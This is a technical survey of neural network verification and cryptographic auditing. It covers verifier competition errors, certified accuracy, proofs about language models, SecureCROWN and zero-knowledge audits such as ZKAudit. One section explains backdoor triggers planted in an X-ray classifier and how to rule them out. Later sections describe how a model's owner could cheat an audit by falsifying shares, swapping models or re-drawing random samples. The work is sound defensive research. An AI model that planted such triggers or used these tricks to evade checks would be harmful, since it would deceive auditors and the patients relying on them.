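Agate's 955 errors are probably almost all of the harmless kind. Agate is an early prototype, and its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. It made 661 errors on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, where the two leading verifiers found genuine violations in 662 instances. Agate probably found most of these violations too but output them incorrectly.

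NeuralSAT was wrong in 3.4% of its answers and nnenum in 4.0%, compared with one in 3,165 for alpha-beta-CROWN. These totals don't show which kind of mistake NeuralSAT and nnenum made. The sentence classifiers also accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58. A verifier that does well elsewhere can evidently make many errors on a single type of query, so an auditor should check its record on networks and specifications like those in the audit.

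The error column can also miss false proofs, because a wrong "proved" goes undetected unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, runs the network on many selected inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it found. This method cannot prove anything, and its developer describes the results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded only two errors, so by the error column alone it looks far more reliable than NeuralSAT.

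ACT's best result raises a similar doubt. It reported proofs for all 200 robustness queries about small image classifiers, while the next best verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, reported 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. No verifier found a counterexample to any of the 200 queries. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it came tenth overall and made ten errors elsewhere, so the result needs an independent check.

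Two benchmarks are designed to test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU turns 100 3SAT puzzles, half solvable and half not, into networks, so the right answers are known. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. Every error recorded for alpha-beta-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple occurred on these two benchmarks. Verifiers may therefore have clean records on the other benchmarks partly because the right answers there are not known. An auditor could likewise mix queries with known answers into the audit.

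The organisers plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions. Requiring a certificate for every proof remains a longer-term goal.

### The size and kind of network

The next table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks. Parameters are the weights and biases, and the third column gives the number of inputs that can vary under the specification.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexamples | Instances |
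|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Binary traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
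| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, an older image classifier, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the verifier proved all 18 of its specifications, though some allow only one pixel to change while others allow all of them to. No verifier proved any specification for the traffic-sign networks, which limit their weights or internal values to +1 and −1.

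The solved shares are also not typical of ordinary images. For the vision transformers and the two photograph collections, the proposers removed images on which a basic CROWN-style calculation already succeeds, so the remaining images are harder than average. They also made the transformers shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify graphics memory as the practical limit on bound propagation. Standard programs keep all the weights and all the coefficients of the linear bounds on one processor. Bounding 100,000 neurons as linear functions of 100,000 inputs takes 10 billion coefficients, which at four bytes each fill 40 GB, more than the graphics processors in the competition have. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques used to train large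 models so that the weights and coefficients can be spread over several processors. This helps with memory, but branch and bound may still need an enormous number of cases.

### Certified accuracy and its price

A user of an image classifier will mostly want to know its certified accuracy, which is 100% minus the verified error. To benchmark certified training, Kaulen trained six classifiers with recent methods and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel.

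| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

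Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 has improved. Gowal and colleagues reached about 50% in 2018, and the best figure here is 66%.

Protecting a network against very small disturbances still greatly reduces its accuracy on unmodified photographs, and the loss grows with the range of disturbances. When the designer trains the standard network for 8/255 instead of 2/255, this accuracy falls by 26 percentage points, even though a change of 8/255 is barely visible in most photographs.

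The wide CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. It may still be more robust, because if every image on which the verifier ran out of time were safe, the certified accuracies would be 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the standard one. An auditor who counts unfinished proofs as failures would prefer the standard network without knowing which is more robust. Longer time limits take a lot of computing. Across the six networks, the verifier spent about 35 days of computing on images for which it ran out of time.

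### Specifications for the whole input space

Unlike local robustness, a global specification covers every input the system could receive. In one competition benchmark, networks mark which states of a controlled machine are safe. Every marked state must respect the safety limits and lead only to other marked states. The leading verifiers settled all twelve instances, proving six and refuting six. But these networks have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs, and their input ranges are far easier to divide into pieces than those of a network that takes photographs.

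Other global specifications compare a network's outputs on two inputs. A network is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. A lender might require a credit model to be monotone in income. To check this, the verifier runs two copies of the network on related inputs and bounds the difference between their outputs. Interval bounds do badly at this. For f(x) = ReLU(x) and inputs x and x + t, with x and t both between 0 and 1, the specification requires f(x) − f(x + t) to be at most zero. Interval bounds put f(x) in [0, 1] and f(x + t) in [0, 2], so they show only that the difference is between −2 and 1, which doesn't prove the specification.

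A zonotope is a description of a set that keeps track of what the two copies share. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines it as a centre plus multiples of unknowns β₁, β₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. Here

x = 0.5 + 0.5β₁ and t = 0.5 + 0.5β₂,

so x + t = 1 + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂. Neither x nor x + t can be negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. Subtracting one from the other cancels β₁ and gives −0.5 − 0.5β₂, which is never above zero, and the proof is complete. If a ReLU's input can have either sign, the verifier uses a linear approximation and adds an interval for its error, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains.

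A new benchmark in the competition had 50 monotonicity queries about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. On networks for database and video-streaming software, alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 194 instances, some of which require monotonicity while others limit the prediction error.

Robustness also has a global version, the subject of *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026). Taken literally, it would require any two nearby inputs to get the same answer. No useful classifier can meet this requirement, because some nearby images will fall on opposite sides of the boundary between "healthy" and "pneumonia". A workable version has to exempt inputs on which the model is nearly undecided, and someone must choose the cutoff.

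Fairness can take the same form, for example as a requirement that two loan applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision. NNV's developers list fairness among the properties their latest version covers, and *Language Models That Walk the Talk* extends formal fairness certificates to language models. Such a proof compares only applicants who match in every other respect, so a model that treats women worse through a related input, such as part-time work, could still pass.

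### Ruling out a planted trigger

A model's trainer can also hide a backdoor in it, so that the model behaves normally until the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a small mark in the corner of an X-ray might make the model answer "healthy" whatever else the image shows. Ordinary test images will almost certainly lack the mark. An auditor could require that no change to the corner alters the answer, but a good model may fail this requirement on a few borderline X-rays.

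A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if one trigger works on many images, and this gives the auditor a weaker condition to prove. The auditor selects K X-rays with pneumonia and asks the verifier to show that

for every pattern t, the model still answers "pneumonia" on at least one of the K X-rays when t is in the corner.

Suppose K is 2 and t is the brightness of a single pixel, from 0 to 1. The model changes its answer on the first X-ray when t is below 0.2 and on the second when t is above 0.8. Neither X-ray passes a local robustness check, but no value of t changes both answers, so the condition holds.

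Proving that no trigger changes the model's answers on all K X-rays becomes too weak a test as K grows. A trigger that works on 95% of X-rays will almost certainly fail on at least one of a hundred, so the model would pass despite its backdoor. The auditor would instead have to prove that no trigger changes more than, say, 80 of the 100 answers, which creates many more cases to rule out. The result would extend to other X-rays only as a statistical estimate, and only for triggers of the size and position the auditor thought of.

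The query needs K copies of the network that share the pattern t. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's query language, added support for applying the same network several times in one query. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe includes such a query, so the competition provides no evidence of how large a network verifiers could handle with one.

### Proofs about language models

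Language models are transformers, networks that represent each piece of text, or token, by a list of numbers called an embedding. Their attention layers decide how much each token should draw on the others by multiplying numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) identifies these products as a reason transformers are so hard to verify. The square of a value between −1 and 1 lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and gives a range of −1 to 1. The next layer then receives this wider range as input.

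Checking every possible prompt is infeasible. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier with only black-box access may have to query all of them in the worst case. It recommends limiting specifications to sets of prompts with a compact description, such as those that fit a certain pattern. It also argues against relying on a limit to how steeply the whole network's output can change. Such limits become very loose over many layers, and enforcing them in training prevents the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks require.

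Casadio and colleagues supplied the competition's only language benchmark, which leaves out the transformer. As in their chatbot example, the verifier examines only small classifiers that take a language model's encodings as input, which leaves the embedding gap open. Even though these networks are tiny and their designers had trained them to resist attacks, 61% of the specifications were false.

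Some researchers have tried to shorten the proof by using knowledge of how a transformer works internally. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) did this for transformers with a single attention layer that had learned to pick the largest of K numbers. It proved a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs, which is more than local robustness provides. For four numbers between 0 and 63, brute force would require running the model on 16.8 million inputs. An explanation of how the model works, such as "it attends most to the largest number and copies it", lets a program skip most of these runs and bound the remaining error from the weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the aim as getting the tightest possible bound from a proof that takes as little computation as possible.

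Better explanations gave shorter proofs, but real weights never match an explanation exactly, and the proof must assume that all the small, patternless differences add up in the worst way. *Compact Proofs* names this as a key obstacle and suggests replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour. These estimates might scale better, but they would not give the auditor a proof.

*BlockCert* (2025) covers models as large as TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. It replaces each of the model's blocks with a more explicit substitute and records how far the two differ. A theorem, which the researchers checked in the proof assistant Lean, then bounds the total error. If the first block's substitute is off by at most e₁, the second's by at most e₂, and the second block can stretch a difference by a factor of at most L, the total error is at most L·e₁ + e₂. With all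 its blocks replaced, TinyLlama predicted a set of difficult prompts almost exactly as well as the original.

The theorem's conclusion is guaranteed only if the block errors are valid bounds. For TinyLlama, the researchers measured these errors on examples, so the errors could be larger on other prompts. Proven bounds might also be too loose to help. If each of 22 blocks added an error of 0.001 and could double the error it received, the bound on the total error would be about 4,200. Even a tight bound would show only that one version of the model resembles another, not that either behaves acceptably.

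*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to the kind of specification an auditor would write. It tests whether the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 keeps predicting the same next token when the numbers representing the text change by up to ε. The method uses zonotopes, but its reliability depends on a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 text samples at ε = 0.002, but at that setting it also passed predictions that were not stable. A factor of 2 lowered the share to 40% and gave no false passes across 450 combinations of sample and ε, including some for a smaller model. These tests don't prove the method sound, so an auditor could not treat a pass as a theorem.

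NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on this problem. Ladner and colleagues list the developers' recent papers, including one on ZonoGPT, which Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026) present as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, some 1,400 times as many as this version of GPT-2. More computing power could reduce that gap, but it may be harder to write specifications that express what an auditor needs to know. A range of 0.002 around a prompt's embeddings probably contains no other real prompt, and proving that the next token is stable establishes little about a whole answer. An auditor of a frontier model would rather know that it never gives usable instructions for making a weapon, but nobody has a formula for which sequences of tokens are such instructions.

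## Verifying robustness without exchanging the model or the data

Every proof so far requires one party to have both the weights and the input. The X-ray company may refuse to hand over its weights, and the auditor may hold patients' X-rays that privacy law forbids it to share. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureCROWN, which lets the company and the auditor compute CROWN's bounds together and reveals only the final bound.

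SecureCROWN relies on secure two-party computation, which began with a problem Andrew Yao posed in 1982, in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, had already used the technique to let a regulator check a model's fairness without seeing the model. Song and colleagues call SecureCROWN the first framework to combine robustness verification with cryptographic privacy. That seems right for bound propagation, but Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, list an earlier system, Phoenix, that applies randomized smoothing to encrypted inputs.

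### Splitting numbers into shares

SecureCROWN calculates with whole numbers that wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴. The scheme can be illustrated with numbers from 0 to 99 that wrap at 100. Suppose one of the company's weights is 3. The company picks a random number, say 28, keeps it, and sends the auditor 75, because 28 + 75 = 103, which wraps to 3. The auditor learns nothing from the 75, since every possible weight was equally likely to produce it. This is called additive secret sharing, and 28 and 75 are the shares. The auditor likewise splits each pixel and sends the company one share. The upper half of the range represents negative numbers, so −3 is 97. SecureCROWN converts fractions to whole numbers by multiplying them by 2²⁶ and rounding down.

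Adding two secret numbers takes little work. Each party adds its own shares of them, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplication is harder, because the product contains terms that combine one party's share with the other's, and neither party can compute these alone.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. A third party, the dealer, splits these into shares and hands them out in advance. The table shows the shares for multiplying the weight w = 3 by a pixel x = 5.

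| Quantity | Value | Company's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 3 | 28 | 75 |
| x | 5 | 18 | 87 |
| a | 12 | 50 | 62 |
| b | 31 | 85 | 46 |
| c = a·b | 72 | 95 | 77 |
| w·x | 15 | 64 | 51 |

The parties exchange their shares of w − a and x − b, so both learn that these are 91 and 74. This gives nothing away, because neither party knows a or b. The product is then

w·x = c + 74·a + 91·b + 91·74.

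Each party evaluates the first three terms with its own shares, and the company adds the last. The company gets 64 and the auditor 51, which add up to 115, or 15 after wrapping.

The dealer needs only the network's public layout and never sees a weight or a pixel. But it must not collude with either party. If it told the auditor that a is 12, the auditor could add 91 and recover the weight. Song and colleagues suggest using protected hardware as the dealer, or a procedure in which the two parties generate the triples themselves.

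### One neuron through the protocol

Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −1 and no bias, its two input pixels are 0.2 and 0.5, and ε = 0.05. Its centre is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and its radius is 0.05 × (3 + 1) = 0.2, so its range is [−0.1, 0.3].

Computing the centre on shares takes few exchanges of messages. With a triple of matrices, the parties can do all of a layer's multiplications in one exchange and add the products without another. Each product has twice as many fractional digits as its factors, and cutting it back to the usual length takes two more exchanges.

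Computing the radius requires absolute values, but a single share doesn't reveal a number's sign. The company's share, 28, could come from 3, if the auditor's share is 75, or from −3, if the auditor's share is 69. SecureCROWN solves this with function secret sharing, in which the dealer splits a function instead of a number. The parties add a random number that neither knows to the secret value and reveal the sum. Each then applies its half of the function to that sum, and the two outputs are shares of μ, which is 1 if the secret value is negative and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the value by 1 − 2μ gives its absolute value, and multiplying it by 1 − μ gives its ReLU. A multiplication needs 192 bits from the dealer, while a ReLU or absolute value needs more than 8,000, so determining signs accounts for much of the preparation.

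The neuron's range includes both negative and positive values, so CROWN bounds its ReLU between two lines. Song and colleagues give both lines the same slope, which here is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The lower line is 0.75t and the upper is 0.75t + 0.075. An ordinary program would first check whether the range lies entirely above zero, entirely below it, or on both sides. Here neither party may learn which case applies, because that depends on the weights and the X-ray. Song and colleagues therefore use one formula for all three:

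slope = ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + s),

where l and u are the ends of the range and s = 0.0001 prevents division by zero. If u is negative, the slope is 0. If l is positive, it is almost exactly 1, and otherwise it is very close to CROWN's slope.

The division takes six of the nine exchanges this formula needs. The parties get a rough value of the reciprocal 1/v from a lookup table and improve it with Newton's method, which replaces a guess g with g·(2 − v·g). For 1/0.4, which is 2.5, a guess of 2.4 becomes 2.496. One step doubles the accuracy from about 13 binary digits to 26. The parties carry out these steps for all the neurons in a layer together, so a wider layer needs more computation but no more exchanges.

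The number of exchanges grows with the square of the network's depth, because to bound each new layer the parties must work backwards through all the earlier ones, with five exchanges per layer. A ten-layer network needs about 300 exchanges.

The constant s also means the method is no longer strictly sound. In the example, it lowers the slope to about 0.7498, so the upper line reaches only 0.299925 at the top of the range, where the neuron can output 0.3. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this could change the result when the final bound is very close to zero, and they leave a provably sound version for future work. As with rounding in the running model, a safety margin would restore the guarantee, but the error can grow exponentially with depth, so the margin could be large.

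### Speed and agreement with ordinary CROWN

Song and colleagues tested eight fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, they took 100 random test images and used the ones it classified correctly. The table shows five of the networks. The last two columns give the dealer's work, which the dealer must repeat for every query.

| Network | Data exchanged | Preparation time | Prepared data |
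|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.77 MB | 0.17 s | 39 MB |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 256 | 32 MB | 4.2 s | 1.6 GB |
| MNIST, 7 layers of 256 | 239 MB | 29 s | 11.9 GB |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 100 | 86 MB | 12 s | 4.5 GB |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 200 | 604 MB | 71 s | 31 GB |

After preparation, a query took between 0.1 seconds for the smallest network on a fast connection and 200 seconds for the largest on a slow one. The largest network still took 151 seconds on the fastest connection, so computation takes most of the time. Each query compares the right class with only one other, so fully checking an image takes nine queries when there are ten classes.

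In more than 1,300 comparisons, SecureCROWN always reached the same verdict as ordinary CROWN. The bounds were usually very close, with an average difference of 0.17% on the images that the largest network passed. The worst average difference was 9%, for the seven-layer MNIST network at ε = 0.1, where neither version could prove anything. Raising s to 0.1 on one MNIST network didn't change any verdicts. These results are good evidence that the errors rarely matter, but there is still no proof of soundness.

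The proofs cover only very small disturbances. The largest network classified 52 of its 100 photographs correctly, and SecureCROWN verified 28 of those at ε = 0.001, which is about a quarter of one grey level. Ordinary CROWN does no better on these networks, so the privacy protection doesn't cause this limit.

A typical X-ray classifier would be much harder to verify because, like most image classifiers, it uses convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights across the whole image. SecureCROWN would have to write out each such layer as a full table, with up to 65,536 rows and columns for the common network ResNet-18, even on images as small as CIFAR-10's. Song and colleagues estimate that verifying it would take terabytes of communication unless the protocol made use of the repeated weights.

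AuditAI's classifier head is the right kind of network for the protocol because it has five fully connected ReLU layers. If the auditor supplied the encoder, the auditor could encode the X-ray and enter the latent code as its secret input, while the company entered only the head's weights. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the protocol would need a separate ε for each entry of the code because AuditAI varies only some of them.

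### What each party learns

At the end, the company sends the auditor its share of the final bound, and the auditor adds it to its own share. The bound is a guaranteed minimum for the correct class's lead over one other class. If it is positive, the auditor counts the model as robust against that class. Otherwise, the result is "unknown". The company doesn't learn the X-ray, its label, ε or the result. Both parties know how many layers the network has and how wide they are.

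Keeping the X-rays secret also makes the audit harder to game. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020) warns that a model owner who knows the test data may be able to design an unfair model that passes, and the same could happen with robustness.

Song and colleagues prove that the auditor learns only the bound, but the bound depends on the weights. If the auditor sets ε close to zero, the bound nearly equals the difference between two of the model's scores on an input the auditor chooses. The company cannot see ε, so it wouldn't notice. With enough of these bounds, the auditor could train a copy of the model. The company should therefore limit the number of queries or insist on a protocol that reveals only whether the model passed. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes a fairness check of that kind.

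The auditor is also the only party who can be sure of the result. A hospital has no certificate to check, and a company whose model fails cannot confirm that the auditor reported the bound truthfully.

### If one party breaks the rules

Song and colleagues assume that both parties are semi-honest, meaning they follow every step of the protocol but may try to learn from the messages they receive. This is a strong assumption about a company that earns money when its model passes. Suppose the true bound is −3, with shares 28 and 69. If the company sends 38 instead of 28, the auditor gets 107, which wraps to 7, and concludes that the model is robust. The auditor can't detect the change because a share looks random either way.

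An auditor could also cheat. In *CRISP*, Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) discuss similar protocols for running a model on a private input, and cite research showing that a client who breaks the protocol's rules can recover all the weights with far fewer queries than an attacker who sees only the model's answers. The usual defence is a message authentication code, a tag on each share that lets the other party detect any change.

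To estimate the overhead of this protection, Song and colleagues ran their calculation for a five-layer MNIST network in a general-purpose system, with and without it. The protection increased the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the communication from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. SecureCROWN takes 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes for the same network without protection, so a specialised version with protection would probably need much less time and communication than the general-purpose one, but they have not built it.

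Even full protection against cheating would guarantee only a correct calculation on the weights the company enters, so the company could still submit a different model from the one it sells. For example, it could have an accurate X-ray model that is impossible to verify and a less accurate one that is easy to verify. It could follow every rule of the audit using the verifiable model, then sell the other.

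### Tying the audit to one model

A commitment to the weights, a cryptographic value that fixes them without revealing them, would make such a swap detectable. Kilbertus and colleagues use a hash, a short fingerprint that two different models will almost certainly not share, and the regulator keeps it. The same joint computation checks fairness and produces the hash, so the company cannot pass with one set of weights and commit to another.

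Anyone who later receives a decision from the model can challenge it. The company enters its weights again, and the protocol checks that their hash matches the regulator's. It then runs the certified model on that person's data, and the regulator sees whether the answer matches the one the person received. Kilbertus and colleagues admit that no simple technical measure can stop a company from using another model. The challenge detects the switch only if somebody disputes a decision on which the two models differ. For the X-ray company, a hospital would have to question a diagnosis that the audited model would not have given.

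SecureCROWN has no such step. Adding one would mean computing the hash from the same shares as the bounds, and hashing a large model inside a two-party computation is slow. Lycklama and colleagues developed a faster check and measured it at up to 10,000 times the speed of approaches based on hashes and other commitments. Their system, Arc, gives the client a short receipt with each answer, which ties the answer to the model and its training data. A hospital that kept these receipts could have any diagnosis audited later and be sure that the company had entered the original weights, but the company would have to take part in the computation again for each audit.

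## Zero-knowledge proofs made by the designer

In SecureCROWN, the company and the auditor compute together, and only the auditor can be sure of the result. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company does all the computation itself and publishes a short proof, which a hospital or regulator can check years later without seeing the weights. The auditor still has to decide what the company must prove, and on which data.

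### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The company first makes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires a commitment to be hiding, meaning it leaks nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning the company cannot later pass off different weights as the committed ones. A plain hash of the weights is binding but not fully hiding, because anyone who guesses the weights can hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Mixing a long random number into the hash prevents this.

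A zero-knowledge proof involves a public statement and private evidence for it, called the witness. For example, the statement might be that the model behind a certain commitment correctly diagnoses 95% of 500 listed X-rays, and the witness would be the model's weights and the random number used in the commitment. A company with a valid witness can always produce a proof that passes the check, and the proof reveals only that the statement is true. Without a valid witness, the company could produce such a proof only through extraordinary luck or by breaking the cryptography. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the soundness of a verifier such as CROWN, which is mathematically certain if the code is correct.

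*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses ZK-SNARKs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that are very short and need no exchange of messages. The company writes every intermediate value of its calculation into a large grid of whole numbers. Public rules specify which cells must be equal, which must appear together in a fixed table, and which must satisfy a polynomial equation. For a ReLU, for example, the table lists all permitted pairs of input and output.

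Some operations are easier to check than to compute. To show that 7 divided by 4, rounded to the nearest whole number, is 2, the company supplies a remainder r and proves that

2·7 + 4 = 2·4·2 + r, with r at least 0 and less than 8.

Here r is 2, so the equation holds. No other whole-number answer would leave a remainder in the permitted range.

The proof system turns the grid and its rules into polynomials, commits to them, and tests the required equations at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at most at 1,000 points, so if the point comes from 10²⁰ possible values, a false equation will almost certainly fail. Random masking prevents the revealed values from disclosing anything about the rest. The company can derive the random point from a hash of its own commitments, so nobody else has to take part.

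### ZKAudit step by step

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call their protocol ZKAudit. It covers the training of a model as well as later questions about it.

1. The designer commits to every training example and publishes the commitments.
2. Public random numbers fix the order in which training uses the examples. Otherwise, the designer could choose an order that plants hidden behaviour.
3. Training starts from random weights or a public model. For each batch of examples, the designer proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed examples.
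4. The designer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. A user proposes an audit function F of the data and weights. The designer computes it and publishes the result, with a proof that F ran on the committed data and weights.

The data and weights stay hidden, but the architecture doesn't, because the rules of the grid depend on it. The result of F also becomes public. If F returned the training data, the proof would still work but the data would be revealed, so the designer has to agree to each function.

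Proving the training steps was the main technical difficulty. Each step changes the weights very little, and crude rounding can erase the change. Earlier proofs of a model's output had always rounded down. Rounding to the nearest number instead raised the top-five accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers, meaning how often the right class was among the model's top five answers, by 10 to 11 percentage points. But more precision needs larger tables. Proving a training step on one image for a version of MobileNet, a compact image classifier, took 47.5 seconds at the lowest precision tested and 328 seconds at the highest. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds in both cases.

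At the highest precision, the trained models lost little accuracy. A classifier of skin diseases reached 38.5%, against 39.0% with ordinary arithmetic, and the differences for flowers and cars were similar. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that a designer could prove a training run for as little as $282 and stay within one percentage point of ordinary accuracy. They estimated the cost for a small CIFAR-10 network at $2,417. Training the same network by secure joint computation would cost $475,234 in data transfer alone and would not protect against a party that breaks the rules.

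Their example audits, priced in 2024 at the rates of a cloud provider, varied widely in cost.

| Audit | What the designer computes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | An item's place in a film recommender's ranking, from 600 samples | $0.42 |
| Censorship, to within 1 percentage point | The same, from 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Copyright | Whether any of 1,020 flower photographs resembles a protected work | $108 |
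| Counterfactual | How recommendations change after retraining with altered inputs | $8,456 |

The counterfactual audit takes much more computation than the censorship audits because it requires two proved training runs, while the censorship audits only sample the model's output. Their sample sizes leave a 10% chance that the estimate is off by more than the stated margin.

ZKAudit relies on its cryptography and setup, not on trust in the designer. A long training run needs millions of proofs, and one forged proof would break the guarantee. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculate that needing this many proofs reduces the system's 128 bits of security by about 25, which still leaves forgery infeasible. The version they tested also needs public parameters built from a number that must stay unknown to everyone. More than 75 participants generated these parameters together, and the result is secure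 if at least one of them was honest.

A larger gap is that the company could have committed to mislabelled X-rays, and the proof would still show that training used the committed examples. ZKAudit does not protect against manipulated data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a full audit would need separate proofs of where the data came from and how the designer prepared it.

### Training, outputs and properties

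A proof of training shows that the weights came from running a stated procedure on committed data. It does not directly show what the model does, since a faultless procedure can produce a poor classifier.

A proof of inference establishes that a particular output came from the committed model. If every diagnosis came with such a proof, the company could not swap models after the audit. But a thousand diagnoses with proofs would still test the model on only a thousand X-rays.

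A proof of robustness must show that a property holds for every input in a range. To do this in zero knowledge, the designer would have to prove that a sound bound computed from the committed weights meets the specification.

Luck and colleagues examined nine systems for certifying models cryptographically. The systems certify accuracy, fairness or differential privacy (a limit on what a model can reveal about any one training example), but none certifies robustness itself. The closest is a system by Yadav and colleagues that certifies individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar decisions. This requirement has much the same form as local robustness.

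Nothing in the mathematics prevents a zero-knowledge proof of robustness, because ZKAudit's function F could be interval bound propagation. The only new operation is the absolute value of a weight. For a weight w, the company supplies a number s and proves that

(s − w)·(s + w) = 0 and s ≥ 0,

which forces s to equal |w|. The rounding would have to change, though. If the true radius of a neuron's range is 0.24 and the grid stores one decimal place, rounding to the nearest value gives 0.2, and the range may miss values the neuron can take. The radius has to round up to 0.3. More generally, every lower end must round down and every upper end must round up.

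The cost looks manageable for small networks. Interval bounds take no more computation than a training step. If each bound took 328 seconds to prove, as the slowest MobileNet step did, a thousand X-rays would cost about $120 at the price Waiwitlikhit and colleagues paid. This is a rough estimate, and it assumes the company used certified training.

For tighter results, the company could run branch and bound privately and then prove that a checker accepts the resulting Farkas certificate. The checker's simple arithmetic suits a grid of constraints. The certificate would stay hidden along with the weights. But the proof would have to cover every leaf of the search tree, so a long search would still take a lot of computation to prove.

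### Larger models and partial proofs

Proofs of inference have reached much larger models than proofs of training. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needs around 15 minutes to prove one output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Proofs of inference reached 70 billion parameters in 2026 by covering less of the calculation.

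*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a language model's calculation into chunks. The company first commits to the values that pass between all the chunks, and a random draw then decides which chunks it must prove. It must always prove the first and last chunks, which ties the proof to the actual prompt and answer. On TinyLlama, proving all 47 chunks took 1,256 seconds, and proving seven took 277 seconds.

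For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Lim and Yong proved five of 163 chunks in 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. The whole run took 13.9 hours, almost all of it spent running the model in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires. Preparing the model took another 5.4 hours, but a company would do this only once.

Three of the five chunks were drawn at random from the 161 in the middle. If exactly one of those 161 was wrong, the chance of catching it was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. A 1.9% chance of being caught might deter a company that answers thousands of queries and faces a large penalty, but it gives very little assurance to a patient with a single diagnosis.

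A dishonest company can also manipulate the random draw if the draw depends only on the company's own commitments. The company can change a commitment slightly and draw again until the sample misses the false chunk. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore want an outside party to record one set of commitments per request and then supply the random number.

Lim and Yong's system is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs may leak information about the weights. Whoever generated its test parameters could also exploit them. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the protocol commercially, but they state these limits plainly. In their tests, the whole-number version of TinyLlama and the original ranked the same next token first in about 85% of cases, so a proof about one is not a proof about the other.

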